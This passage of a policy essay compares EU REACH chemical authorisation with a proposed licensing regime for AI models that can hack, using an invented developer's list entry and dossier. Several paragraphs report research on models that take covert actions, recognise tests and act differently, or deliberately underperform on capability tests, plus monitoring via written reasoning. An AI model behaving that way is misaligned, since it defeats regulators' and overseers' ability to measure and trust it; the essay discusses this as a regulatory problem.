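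Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Rules for companies can also cover risks that are not features of any model, such as stolen research secrets or sabotage by staff. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, also favours rules aimed at companies and other "inputs". Leicht objects that product regulation counts harms but not benefits, even though the same knowledge that makes a model a good tutor also makes it useful to criminals. This objection is weaker against a REACH-style regime than against a plain safety standard, because the Commission can weigh benefits when it grants permission. Leicht also points out that product rules miss models a developer uses only internally.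 A REACH-style ban would cover those models, because it applies to a company's own use of a listed substance as well as its sale.

Under the company approach, a high spending threshold spares start-ups, which Ball and Ramakrishnan count as an advantage, but it would also exempt a small firm that adapts an open-weight model for hacking. And a list of companies does not specify which capabilities they may supply, or to whom.

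A ban on a capability comes closest to Article 57, because both start from the potential for harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan object, with good reason, that experts disagree about what the dangerous properties are and how to measure them, and that developers have a reason not to look for a capability if finding it would lead to a ban. But they concede that a direct trigger might work once models clearly show dangerous properties. Hacking is nearer to that point than deception, because a tester can count successful break-ins.

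The second objection needs a different remedy, which is to make the duty to test independent of the result. The law could require every developer above a spending threshold to test its models, whatever it expects to find, and treat an untested model as if it had the capability, much as ECHA assumes the worst case when data are missing. Each of the four objects would then have a separate role. The authority would list a capability, large companies would have to test for it, the tests would show which models have it, and permission would cover a particular use. This arrangement is compatible with much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument, because they want to reduce the role of model and use rules, not abolish them.

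Listing an AI capability would demand more than listing a chemical does. ECHA proves once that a chemical is hazardous, and afterwards nobody seriously disputes whether a drum contains it. An AI authority would have to show that a capability is hazardous, and then someone would have to determine whether each new model has it.

### Measuring a capability

A capability threshold needs a task, a score and fixed conditions. For hacking, testers could build isolated copies of real programs containing flaws known to them but never published. They would give the model a target, tools and a computing budget, and measure the share of programs it breaks into without help. If that share reaches the threshold, the model is covered.

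Test conditions can affect the result as much as the model does. Suppose a model succeeds on a program in one attempt out of ten. With ten independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, so a test that allows one attempt understates what an attacker could do with ten. Weak tools can also lower the score, as can a short time limit if the model improves with more time to think. Safeguards that make the model refuse should be off during this test because they bear on risk, and the applicant can present them as evidence later. The score may also be too high if some of the flaws were in the training data, or too low if the model recognises the test and holds back.

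Chance can also affect whether a model is banned. In a hypothetical test of 40 programs with a threshold of 20 per cent, eight successes would trigger the ban. A model with a true success rate of 15 per cent would still reach eight about one time in four, and one with a true rate of 25 per cent would fall short nearly one time in five. With 400 programs and a threshold of 80 successes, both errors become rare, and the weaker model would reach the threshold less than one time in a hundred. A ban based on a single number therefore needs a large test, or a band around the threshold within which the authority tests again.

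"Hacking ability" covers at least two abilities, finding flaws and exploiting them, and a model may pass the threshold for one and be a doubtful case on the other. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found a clear gain in exploiting flaws but not in finding them. A list entry that requires both abilities would leave out a model that is excellent at exploiting flaws other people have found, while one that requires either would cover many ordinary security tools. The authority's choice between them depends partly on which harm it fears more.

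A ban could also come too late. The review estimates that other leading models would match Mythos at exploitation about seven months later if the trend holds. REACH would allow melamine's users 42 months between listing and ban. If an AI authority took as long, the capability would have been common for years before the ban took effect.

### What slips past the line

The chromium cases have close parallels in AI. A fine-tuned copy of a listed model, which someone has trained further on extra examples, resembles chromic acid because it comes directly from the listed item and costs little to make. Another developer's model with the same ability resembles barium chromate because it does the same job but has a different origin. A list of named models would miss both, but a list of capabilities would in principle cover them if somebody tested the models.

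Models just below the threshold are harder to deal with. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large one. They also imagine a developer with a very capable model that lacks sensitive information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Neither may be a serious danger alone, but the two might be together. Software tools can also push a model over the threshold. Testers should therefore evaluate each model together with the best tools and companion models that a user could reasonably add.

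REACH has a precedent for substances that become hazardous only after they change. Octylphenol ethoxylates, a group of industrial chemicals, do not disrupt hormones themselves, but they break down into octylphenol, which does, so the authorities identified them as substances of very high concern. By the same reasoning, an authority could list a model that falls below the threshold if a small amount of further training reliably pushes it above. The authority would need to define how much training counts as small, because almost any model could cross the threshold with enough training.

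Grouping should not extend to every model derived from a listed one. A small derived model may, like the lead chromates, be unable to do the dangerous job. Regulators could reasonably presume that derived models are covered and let their makers show otherwise with a test. The alternative is to prepare a separate dossier for each one, as with cadmium compounds, but derived models multiply much faster.

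### A draft list entry

In this hypothetical example, a developer named Varnholt has a model, Varnholt 4, that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. Twelve security firms already have trial access, and Varnholt wants to supply 60 firms it has vetted so that they can find and repair flaws in their clients' systems. The authority has shown that the capability is hazardous and adopts the entry below. The names, dates and figures are invented, except for the spending threshold, which comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording.

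| Part of the entry | Invented text |
|---|---|
| Capability | Finding and exploiting serious software flaws with no human help once a user has named the target |
| Threshold | Success on at least 80 of 400 programs in the authority's test, with safeguards off, strong tools and a fixed computing budget |
| Systems covered | Any model that reaches the threshold, alone or combined with tools and other models; any adapted copy of one, until a test shows that it falls below; any untested frontier model from a developer that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
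| Acts covered | Giving anyone access, publishing the weights, and the developer's own use |
| Date of listing | 1 January 2028 |
| Latest application date | 1 March 2028 |
| Sunset date | 1 July 2028 |
| Exemptions | Tests by the authority, or by evaluators it has approved, on systems cut off from outside networks |

The two dates matter only for models already in use, such as Varnholt 4. A model that first appears in August 2028 falls under the ban from its first day. Varnholt gets two months to apply, compared with the 18 to 24 months that ECHA proposed in its latest round. Two months is very short for a company starting with no evidence, but a developer with a standing duty to test should already have much of it. If Varnholt applies in time, it may keep the model in use past the sunset date while the authority decides, as under REACH.

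The entry covers a company's own use as well as supply, as REACH authorisation does, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. REACH exempts research that uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, but the entry has no exemption for small quantities. The one-tonne limit may restrict the harm a laboratory can do with a solvent, whereas a single copy of a model can run thousands of times. The approved tests must therefore take place on isolated systems.

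Varnholt would probably ask for a general exemption for defensive security work. Under Article 58's standard, the authority should refuse unless another law already controls who does such work and how they keep the model secure. Otherwise any customer could call its purpose defensive, and nobody would examine the safeguards. Varnholt therefore has to apply, and it now carries the burden of proof.

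## What the applicant must submit and prove

A company that wants to keep using a listed chemical must justify that use in a dossier, which it can prepare alone or with other companies. Article 62 of REACH requires the applicant to identify the substance, specify the uses, and attach a chemical safety report and an analysis of alternatives. An applicant that finds a suitable alternative must add a plan for switching to it. A socio-economic analysis is optional, but most applicants supply at least part of one, according to ECHA's *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021).

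### The parts of the dossier

The description of the use determines what the other documents must cover. Under ECHA's *Checklist for preparing an application for authorisation or a review report* (2017), an applicant should describe each task, how long it lasts, how often workers do it, and where. The applicant should also give the number of sites and the tonnage, and should not assume that readers know the process.

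The chemical safety report assesses both hazard and exposure. For a substance with a safe dose, the applicant derives a no-effect level, the highest exposure at which it expects no harm, and then estimates how much workers and the public take in. Exposure divided by the no-effect level gives a risk ratio, which should be below 1. For substances without a known safe dose, including many carcinogens, the applicant estimates the extra risk of disease instead. ECHA also wants proof that safeguards work in practice. For instance, a factory that relies on fume extraction should report how well the system is meant to perform and show that it performs that well. The factory should also estimate exposure with and without masks and gloves.

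In the analysis of alternatives, the applicant explains what the substance does and whether a safer substance or process could do the same job at an affordable cost. The socio-economic analysis compares continued use with what would happen after a refusal, such as closures, lost jobs or imports.

Applying costs about €200,000 per use, according to Speciality Chemicals Magazine's *ECHA*, a report on the agency's 2021 study. The average application covers 1.6 uses, so it costs roughly €320,000. Applicants together spent €7–9 million in an average year. The Chemical Industries Association puts ECHA's standard fee at just over €54,000, before the inflation adjustment described in ECHA's *Commission strengthens European Chemicals Agency* (2025). The fee rises with the number of uses, substances and applicants, and small firms can get up to 90 per cent off, according to ECHA's *Applications for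 authorisation under REACH*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/895* (2018) raised the charge for each extra use to slightly less than the basic fee, to reflect the agency's workload. These sums would be small for a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research, but they could stop a small firm that wants to sell an adapted copy of a listed model.

### How outsiders and committees test the claims

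Once the applicant has paid, ECHA publishes broad information on the use and invites comments for eight weeks. Anyone may respond, but the consultation is about alternatives, so it mainly suits competitors and campaigners who know of a safer product. RAC and SEAC can then send written questions to the applicant and to those who commented. They can also call a meeting with the applicant, known as a trialogue, and invite outsiders. ECHA's *Handling applications for authorisation and review reports under REACH* (2023) gives the committees ten months from payment to agree draft opinions. The applicant then has two months to comment on the drafts, and the committees have two more months to finish.

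Three recycling companies, Vinyloop Ferrara and Plastic Planet of Italy and Stena Recycling of Sweden, submitted one of the early dossiers in August 2013. They recycled soft PVC, mainly from old cables, that contained up to 20 per cent DEHP, a plastic softener. DEHP was on the Authorisation List because it can damage the developing reproductive system of boys exposed in the womb. The companies sold the recycled PVC to manufacturers across Europe and estimated that fewer than 100 sites would process it, but gave no exact number or locations.

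The companies tried to show that workers' exposure was below the no-effect level. They took the highest median from studies of DEHP in workers' bodies and multiplied it by four to approximate the level that only one worker in ten exceeds. RAC compared the result with its own no-effect level and also considered workplace air measurements. The table gives the figures from ECHA's *Opinion on an Application for Authorisation for Bis(2-ethylhexyl) phthalate (DEHP) use* (2014).

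| Calculation | Exposure | No-effect level | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, from body measurements | 94 µg per kg of body weight a day | 224 µg per kg a day | 0.4 |
| RAC, from the same measurements | 94 µg per kg a day | 94 µg per kg a day | 1.0 |
| RAC, from the highest air measurement | 1,889 µg per cubic metre | 878 µg per cubic metre | 2.2 |

The companies' no-effect level was higher partly because they allowed for less variation between workers, using a factor of 3 where ECHA's guidance uses 5. RAC had published its own value four months before the companies applied and saw no new evidence to justify a different one.

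RAC had more serious doubts about the exposure data. The body measurements came from only two countries, and one of the studies dated from 1993. None of the air measurements came from work with recycled PVC. The workplaces where researchers had taken the measurements did not seem to have the safeguards that the companies described. RAC also objected to long-term averages, because a single day of high exposure at a critical point in pregnancy might cause the damage. It concluded that the companies had not shown that they controlled the risk to workers.

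SEAC also found gaps. The companies put the cost of a refusal at €210–275 million over 2015–2020, but this included their own lost turnover. SEAC objected that turnover is not the same as a cost to society, and that rival recyclers would probably take over much of the business. The companies had not estimated the damage to health because they had expected to prove that exposure was safe, so SEAC could not calculate whether the benefits exceeded the harm. It supported authorisation on qualitative grounds: 80 to 160 workers were directly exposed, up to 200 jobs were at stake, more plastic would go to landfill or incinerators, and no alternative was likely for at least ten years.

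SEAC could not check the companies' prices for waste plastic either, and accepted them partly because nobody had contradicted them in the consultation. The lack of objections is weak evidence, because outsiders have eight weeks to comment and cannot see the confidential calculations behind the companies' argument.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision granting an authorisation for uses of bis(2-ethylhexyl) phthalate (DEHP)* (2016) granted permission on the ground that the benefits outweighed the risks. SEAC had recommended a review period of seven years, but the Commission allowed only four from the sunset date, citing poor exposure data. It also ordered the recyclers and their customers to collect the missing data after authorisation by measuring workers' exposure, and to report the results if they applied for renewal.

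### Complete is not the same as convincing

ClientEarth asked the Commission to review this decision, and sued when it refused. The group argued that an application with such a poor safety report did not meet the requirements of Article 62. In *ClientEarth v Commission* (2019), the General Court held that Article 62 is a formal requirement. An application is complete if it contains every document the law lists and officials can verify them. The Commission must decide separately whether the documents are convincing, when it applies the legal tests for granting permission. The recyclers' application was therefore complete, even though it had failed to convince RAC.

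The court also ruled that the Commission may not grant even a conditional authorisation if the evidence does not satisfy the legal tests, because conditions cannot make up for missing evidence. But the judges found that the Commission had not done this. In their view, the uncertainty about workers' exposure had only changed the legal ground for the decision, and SEAC's support indicated that the uncertainty had "ultimately been dispelled". This is hard to accept, since SEAC had said that it could not quantify the remaining risk.

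The outcome also qualifies the principle from the lead chromate case that an applicant bears the remaining doubt. An application can fail because of doubt about whether alternatives exist, but the recyclers lost only the easier legal route and three years of the recommended review period because of doubt about exposure. Wirth and colleagues are unsure whether the Commission could reject even a very uncertain application if the applicant adequately describes the economic effects and the lack of alternatives.

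ClientEarth appealed. By then the main dispute was about hormone disruption, which ECHA had added to DEHP's entry on the Candidate List in 2014, before the Commission decided. The Authorisation List still included DEHP only for reproductive toxicity. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the court, thought the Commission should not have disregarded hormone disruption, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-458/19 P ClientEarth v Commission* (2021). The judges disagreed and dismissed the appeal on 6 October 2021 (Danish case report *MRF 2021.264*, 2021). Ribes Ortega (2023), in *The Law Is Elastic but Does Not Bend*, explains that they counted only hazards already on the Authorisation List, because a substance on the Candidate List may never be moved there. The EU added hormone disruption to DEHP's entry on the Authorisation List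 after the judgment.

The same rule would be risky for AI, because a developer whose model is listed for its hacking ability could leave out what it knows about the model's skill in biology. An AI law should require applicants to disclose every severe hazard they know of, not only the one that triggered the ban.

### Weak dossiers and who repairs them

The recyclers' dossier was not unusual. Wirth and colleagues studied ten applications and found that several described working conditions and safeguards in too little detail. RAC often could not tell whether an applicant had described its customers' real workplaces or idealised ones. RAC now commonly redoes or adapts the risk assessment itself. This lets it reach a conclusion, but takes a lot of its time and moves part of the applicant's job back to the authorities.

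SEAC likewise corrected many economic claims, for example by counting estimated losses for one year instead of twelve. The corrections did not change the overall balance in the cases studied. Few workers handled each substance and the economic losses were large, so the calculated benefits often exceeded the harm to health a hundredfold. Wirth and colleagues doubt that this method could ever favour refusal when only workers are at risk. The committees' scrutiny did affect the terms of permission, and by ECHA's count they recommended extra safeguards or monitoring in 52 per cent of their opinions.

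Wirth and colleagues suggest two remedies. RAC could stop repairing bad assessments and assume a reasonable worst case, leaving the applicant to bear the consequences of any overestimate. Or ECHA could reject a poor dossier at the completeness check and give the applicant one chance to resubmit, with temporary permission for at least two years so that production does not stop. Early rejection is currently unlikely because the committees usually decide whether an application is complete only when they agree their draft opinions.

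An AI authority could use the first remedy without much difficulty. If a developer cannot show that its safeguards work, the authority would assess the model as if it had none. Two more years of supply would be too long for a hazardous model, so the second remedy needs an earlier and stricter check. The General Court noted that ClientEarth had offered no objective criterion for when a dossier is deficient enough to count as incomplete. A legislator can set such criteria, for example by requiring tests on the version that the developer will supply, a minimum number of attacks on the safeguards, and complete logs. An official could check these points within days.

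### From dossier to safety case

Each part of the REACH dossier has a rough counterpart for AI:

| REACH dossier | What it must establish | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the use | Who does what, where and how often | Intended users, their tasks, and the tools they connect to the model |
| Safety report: hazard | How much harm the substance can do | Capability tests with safeguards off |
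| Safety report: exposure | How much reaches people despite safeguards | Safeguard tests, protection of the weights, records of real use |
| Analysis of alternatives | Whether something safer would do the job | Comparison with weaker models and ordinary software |
| Socio-economic analysis | What society gains and loses | Benefits to users and the public, set against expected harm |

A safety case would combine these parts into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer divides the overall claim into smaller ones until a test or record can support each.

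Suppose Varnholt claims that criminals are unlikely to get hold of its model through one of the 60 security firms. If each firm has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45 per cent. If monitoring stops nine out of ten intruders in time, the chance of misuse falls to about 6 per cent. But this assumes that monitoring works equally well against every intruder. A criminal using a stolen password may look exactly like the employee it belongs to, in which case the true figure is closer to 45 per cent. In a safety case, Varnholt would have to state that assumption, and a reviewer could challenge it.

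In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues use the title phrase for a reversed burden of proof, under which developers of high-risk AI would have to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The evidence would cover the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, along with the company's security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. The evidence about the company has little place in a REACH dossier, which is mostly about the process the company runs. But a test based only on risk thresholds would not count benefits, which decided the DEHP case.

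The simplest safety argument is that a model is unable to do serious harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists this first among four kinds of argument. Varnholt cannot use it, because its model is under the ban for having the capability, so it has to argue that its controls are good enough.

Two papers from 2025 sketch how a developer might do that. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues argue that a hypothetical AI agent working inside a company could not leak sensitive data even if it tried. Testers build versions of the model that do try, and the developer then has to show that the controls will work at least as well in real use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, testers measure how much effort a human attacker needs to get past the safeguards, and the developer estimates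 how many would-be attackers that effort would deter. The second approach fits Varnholt's main problem better, though the developer's estimate is much harder to check than the testers' measurement.

Both papers describe hypothetical developers, but companies have begun to write comparable arguments about real models. In 2025 Anthropic argued in a pilot report that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low, and the independent evaluator METR reviewed the report. Such a report resembles a REACH dossier, except that the company, rather than the European Commission, decides how much risk is acceptable.

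### If nobody can prove a model safe

Under REACH, applicants must provide evidence to a stated standard, such as a risk ratio below 1, though the recyclers got permission even after missing it. Critics of a reversed burden object that nobody knows how to prove an advanced model safe, so requiring proof would amount to a total ban. They are right if "prove" means ruling out all harm, but no chemical company could meet that demand either.

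A standard of this kind can be statistical. If testers make 300 independent attempts to defeat a safeguard and all of them fail, the authority can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below 1 per cent. The objection still has some force when the possible harm is extreme. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need to make about three million attempts, all of them unsuccessful. A legislator who requires tests alone to show that level of safety is in practice banning the model, and should ban it openly. Otherwise the standard has to take account of measures that limit the damage when a safeguard fails, such as keeping the model on isolated machines.

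The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. RAC doubted that the recyclers' measurements did. The problem is bigger for AI because a model may recognise a test and behave differently, which has no equivalent in how a rat's body handles DEHP in a toxicity study.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

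But the models' written reasoning often included remarks that they might be under test, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced the rate of covert actions. A committee could not tell from the lower rate alone how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

Reading a model's written reasoning is a partial check. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it can reveal an intention to misbehave, but they warn that it misses some misconduct and could become less useful if developers change how they build and train models.

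These findings matter most for claims about how a model will behave and for low scores on capability tests, since a model could deliberately underperform. They matter much less for a filter outside the model, a limit on the number of requests or a locked-down network, which work the same way whether or not the model detects a test. An applicant should therefore base as much of its case as possible on such controls, and an authority should discount promises about the model's character.

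### Varnholt's dossier

Varnholt files on 20 February 2028, nine days before the latest application date. All the contents below are invented.

| Part | What Varnholt submits |
|---|---|
| Use | 60 named firms and 900 named employees; work only on systems whose owners have agreed in writing; the model stays on Varnholt's servers |
| Capability tests | Success on 148 of 400 programs with safeguards off, against a threshold of 80 |
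| Safeguard tests | 600 attempts by outside testers to aim the model at a system without its owner's consent, of which 3 succeeded |
| Model's own conduct | Logs of 20,000 jobs at the 12 trial firms; in 4 jobs the model reached a system outside its target |
| Security | Report by an outside team that spent six weeks trying to steal the weights |
| Other hazards | Results of tests in biology and on deception |
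| Alternatives | Results for the weaker Varnholt 3 and two ordinary security scanners on the same 400 programs |
| Benefits and harms | 310 serious flaws repaired during the trial; an estimate of the damage from one successful misuse |
| Public summary | Users, purposes and safeguards in outline, without attack details |

The dossier is complete, so the authority opens the consultation. Security researchers can comment on the public summary, but they cannot see the attack logs. The authority therefore gives the logs to two independent evaluators and does not treat the lack of public comments on them as agreement.

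The risk committee first asks about the safeguard tests. Three of 600 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.5 per cent, although the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3 per cent. Like RAC with the recyclers' averages, the committee cares more about the worst case, because an attacker can keep trying. At 0.5 per cent per attempt, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Varnholt replies that it suspends an account after five blocked requests. The committee asks for proof that the suspension worked during the trial, and that a suspended user could not continue from a colleague's account.

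The committee's second question is whether the logs from the 12 trial firms represent the other firms. The logs are the dossier's best evidence of how the model behaves, because they record real work, which has fewer cues that could make the model act as it would in a test. But Varnholt chose the trial firms and may have chosen the most careful ones. The recyclers had the same problem when they used measurements from some factories to describe up to 100 others. Until Varnholt has data from the remaining 48 firms, the committee assumes that their controls are worse.

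## The grounds on which permission is granted

Article 60 of REACH, which *Granting of authorisations* (2016) reproduces in full, gives the Commission two grounds for authorising a use. HSE's *Applying for a UK REACH Authorisation*, a guide to the version of REACH that Britain kept after leaving the EU, calls them the adequate control route and the socio-economic route.

### The two routes in Article 60

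On the adequate control route, an applicant must show that exposure stays below a no-effect level, as in the DEHP case. An applicant that shows this is entitled to permission, because under Article 60(2) an authorisation "shall be granted". The Commission does not weigh how useful the product is.

Many of the worst chemicals cannot take this route. Article 60(3) rules out carcinogens, substances that cause genetic damage or harm reproduction, and substances of equivalent concern if nobody can determine a safe level for them. It also rules out all substances listed because they persist and build up in living things, whatever the evidence on exposure. These substances can keep accumulating after release, so a low concentration today is poor evidence of a low one in 20 years.

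Applicants for these substances need the socio-economic route, and so do companies that try the adequate control route and fail, like the PVC recyclers. Under Article 60(4), the socio-economic benefits must outweigh the risk and there must be no suitable alternative. Even then, the Commission "may" grant permission but does not have to. According to ClientEarth's *Socio-economic assessment and REACH authorisation* (2021), companies cannot show adequate control in the great majority of applications, so most applications depend on this route.

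"Proof of safety" is therefore a poor description of what most applicants provide. On the socio-economic route, a company can concede that its process will cause cancer, estimate how many cases, and still get permission. In February 2026, for example, the Commission let the Portuguese company Doureca keep using chromium trioxide until July 2030 to put a decorative finish on plastic car parts. In its published summary, the European Commission (2026) gives its reasons in one sentence, which restates the two conditions.

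A successful applicant must still cut exposure as far as is technically and practically possible, under Article 60(10). The European Commission can also impose extra conditions when the risk is high. It did so in another chromium trioxide decision, after noting that the estimated cancer risk was higher than in comparable applications.

### What a cancer costs and what a refusal costs

Chromium trioxide contains hexavalent chromium, or Cr(VI), which causes lung cancer when inhaled. RAC published its estimate of the danger in advance so that applicants would know how it was likely to judge them. ECHA's *Application for Authorisation* (2013) puts the extra risk of dying from lung cancer at 4 in 1,000 for each microgram of Cr(VI) per cubic metre of air. That estimate is for someone who breathes the air at work eight hours a day, five days a week, for 40 years.

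The figure comes from studies of workers at two American plants, in Baltimore and Painesville. Breathing 12.5 micrograms per cubic metre for 40 years roughly doubled a worker's risk of dying from lung cancer. About 50 in 1,000 European men die from it anyway, so doubling that adds another 50 in 1,000, and dividing by 12.5 gives 4 in 1,000 per microgram. RAC assumed that the added risk falls in proportion to exposure, down to zero, and acknowledged that this might overstate the risk at low exposures. Because RAC could not rule out that Cr(VI) causes cancer by damaging genes, it could not assume a safe level, so applicants for chromium trioxide cannot use the adequate control route.

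Betz-Chrom, a medium-sized company in Gräfelfing, Germany, applied in 2021 to keep plating machine parts with chromium trioxide. The table follows the calculation in ECHA's *Opinion on an Application for Authorisation for Chromium trioxide* (2022), except for the third row, which is a simplified check.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest exposure of any worker | Measurements and modelling of four combined tasks | 0.63 µg per cubic metre |
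| Extra risk of death for that worker over 40 years | 0.63 × 4 in 1,000 | 2.5 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths if all 27 workers had this exposure for 12 years | 27 × 0.0025 × 12/40 | 0.02 |
| Expected cancers, fatal or not, among workers and neighbours | Separate estimates for each task and for 10,000 local people | 0.055 |
| Money value of these cancers | €2.8–4.8 million per death, €0.3–0.4 million per non-fatal case | €0.11–0.18 million |
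| Cost of a refusal over 12 years | Lost profits, closure and unemployment | €9.6–21.6 million |

An expected 0.055 cases means roughly one extra cancer for every 18 plants like this one. More than half of the expected cases are among the neighbours, who each face a risk of only about 1 in 80,000 but far outnumber the workers.

On these figures, refusal would cost at least 53 times as much as the cancers. That cost depends on what Betz-Chrom would do if refused. The company considered sending the work to platers outside Europe or building a new plant there for €9–16 million, but rejected both as unrealistic. It also asked its customers how they would react, but reached no clear answer. It concluded that it would close permanently and dismiss 67 people. SEAC accepted this, but noted that one company's lost profit is not necessarily a loss to the EU economy. The cost of unemployment came to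 about €0.7 million a year, the cost of closing the site to €0.1–1 million, and lost profits to at most €0.1 million.

The next table keeps ECHA's prices but changes the story. All the rows after the first are hypothetical.

| What happens after a refusal | Cost over 12 years | Compared with the highest cancer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The plant closes, as Betz-Chrom predicted | €9.6–21.6 million | 53–120 times as much |
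| Rivals take the orders and hire nine in ten of the workers at once | €2.0–12.8 million | 11–71 times |
| The same, and a buyer takes over the site, so that nobody has to dismantle it | €0.8 million | About 5 times |
| The same, and every worker finds an equal job at once | Close to zero | Less |

ECHA's method values each lost job at about €123,000, so two lost jobs outweigh the highest estimate of the harm to health. The comparison therefore favours refusal only if it would leave almost nobody worse off. Even then, refusal protects people only if the work moves to a safer process, because competitors that also plate with chromium trioxide would otherwise take the work and expose their own workers.

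Betz-Chrom's result is typical. For substances that cause cancer or harm reproduction, ECHA put the benefits of continued use at €8.7 billion a year and the harm to health at €0.5 billion. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate such benefits, and ChemSec's *Lost at SEA* cites ECHA's finding that they did so in 75 per cent of the first 100 opinions. But Betz-Chrom's benefits would outweigh the harm even if they had been greatly exaggerated. The harm can be low at one plant without being negligible across Europe. A proposed restriction on Cr(VI) could prevent an estimated 195 cancer cases a year, according to EuChemS's *ECHA advances proposal to limit harmful chromium(VI) uses*.

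ClientEarth blames the way ECHA frames the comparison. When officials were drafting the guidance, several member states wanted to start from a market without the substance and make applicants justify adding it, but the European Commission insisted on starting from continued use. ClientEarth argues that this directs attention to what the polluter would lose and away from what makers of safer products would gain. However, the difference between the two outcomes is the same from either starting point, and would change only if SEAC counted effects it now leaves out, such as a competitor's new orders.

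Some harms are never given a monetary value. For hormone-disrupting substances, ECHA reports benefits of at least €6.1 billion a year alongside emissions, which it expects to fall from about 10 tonnes in 2020 to 0.7 tonnes in 2032. Because the benefits are in euros and the emissions are in tonnes, whoever decides has to judge whether the benefits justify the emissions.

### Essential use as a third ground

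ClientEarth would drop this kind of economic analysis and ask, among other things, whether a substance's function is critical to health, safety or the functioning of society. That idea comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out most uses of ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1992 its parties agreed to exempt a use only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and had no feasible and acceptable alternative. Asthma inhalers qualified, as did some laboratory work, firefighting and aerospace solvents.

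The European Commission's *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept in EU legislation* (2024) adapts these two conditions for the most harmful chemicals. Officials would judge each use of a substance rather than the product containing it. They might accept a substance in a surgical lamp but not a household one, or in an aircraft's engine but not as decoration on its seats. Uses for convenience, leisure, decoration or luxury would not normally qualify. If a use clearly fails one condition, officials need not examine the other. The criteria have no legal effect until legislators write them into a particular law, so they do not yet add a third route to authorisation under Article 60.

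With such a test, officials would not have to put a monetary value on cancer cases or predict whether a factory will close. Companies would also learn early which uses will not be permitted. Food Packaging Forum's *EU sets ground rules for essential use of hazardous chemicals* describes how the test might apply to packaging, which helps to deliver food and reduce waste but also serves marketing and convenience. The Forum concludes that harmful substances in packaging are probably not essential.

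The essential-use test could block work whose benefits far exceed its harms. *Authorisation Decision* (Casale, 2025) allowed C&E Plating of Birmingham to use chromium trioxide on car badges, civic regalia and jewellery. Three workers were directly exposed. The British regulator valued the harm to health at up to £2,500 over 12 years and the benefits at no less than £0.79 million, including the avoided loss of 11 jobs. Under the essential-use criteria, officials would probably refuse most of this work as decoration, and those jobs would be lost. Supporters of the test can reply that society should not accept any avoidable cancer risk for a car badge. But this is a judgement about what people should value, and officials would be imposing it on the badge's buyers and makers.

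The test can also be too generous. Once a use qualifies as essential and has no alternative, no level of risk rules it out, although the Commission wants conditions to keep exposure low. The qualifying categories include transport, energy, digital infrastructure and defence, and are so broad that a skilled applicant could connect most industrial uses to one of them. The Commission tries to prevent this by requiring a direct link between the substance and the critical service, but officials would have to decide how direct that link must be.

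### Why a hacking model has no safe dose

An AI regulator could not easily copy the adequate control route for hacking. RAC could relate chromium exposure to deaths because exposure has a unit and researchers had counted deaths among workers with different exposures. AI use has no comparable unit, since ten requests to a model may be enough to break into a hospital's network while a million others may do no harm. Researchers also have no equivalent of the Baltimore records to show how often a given amount of access to AI leads to a catastrophic attack.

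An AI safeguard's past failure rate may also be a poor guide to its future one, because attackers adapt. If an extractor removes 95 per cent of chromium fumes today, it should remove about the same share tomorrow. But an attacker who fails to get past a safeguard will try another method, and one who succeeds can tell others how to do it.

For these reasons a legislator should treat a capability like Varnholt's as it would a carcinogen with no safe level, and bar it from the adequate control route. An exception seems reasonable if the model runs on machines with no outside connection and nobody can remove the weights, because the regulator can then inspect a physical barrier, much like a sealed vessel in a chemical plant. The draft list entry already exempts approved tests under these conditions, but isolation is little use to a security firm whose clients are online.

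### Small chances of very large losses

The remaining ground is that the benefits outweigh the risk. In principle, officials can apply this test to a catastrophe by multiplying the loss by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model brings its developer and customers €200 million a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that costs €100 billion. The expected loss is €100 million a year, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 400, the expected loss is €250 million a year and the model fails.

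Nobody knows how to tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened. The benefits, by contrast, are documented in contracts and invoices. An official who weighs the benefits against the risk is therefore comparing a number with a guess, and the applicant makes the first guess. A developer with a strong product and an optimistic view of the risk will usually win such a comparison.

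The developer also does not bear the whole loss. If it owns assets worth €5 billion, it cannot pay more than that, so its own expected loss in this example is €5 million a year rather than €100 million. The rest falls on people who may never have used the model. Betz-Chrom's neighbours are in a similar position, but its fumes can reach only a limited number of people.

Deciding applications one at a time also hides their combined risk. Chromium plants cause many small, separate harms, and the yearly total is fairly predictable, but catastrophes do not average out like this. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe could pass on its own. If a regulator approves 20 such models and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 per cent.

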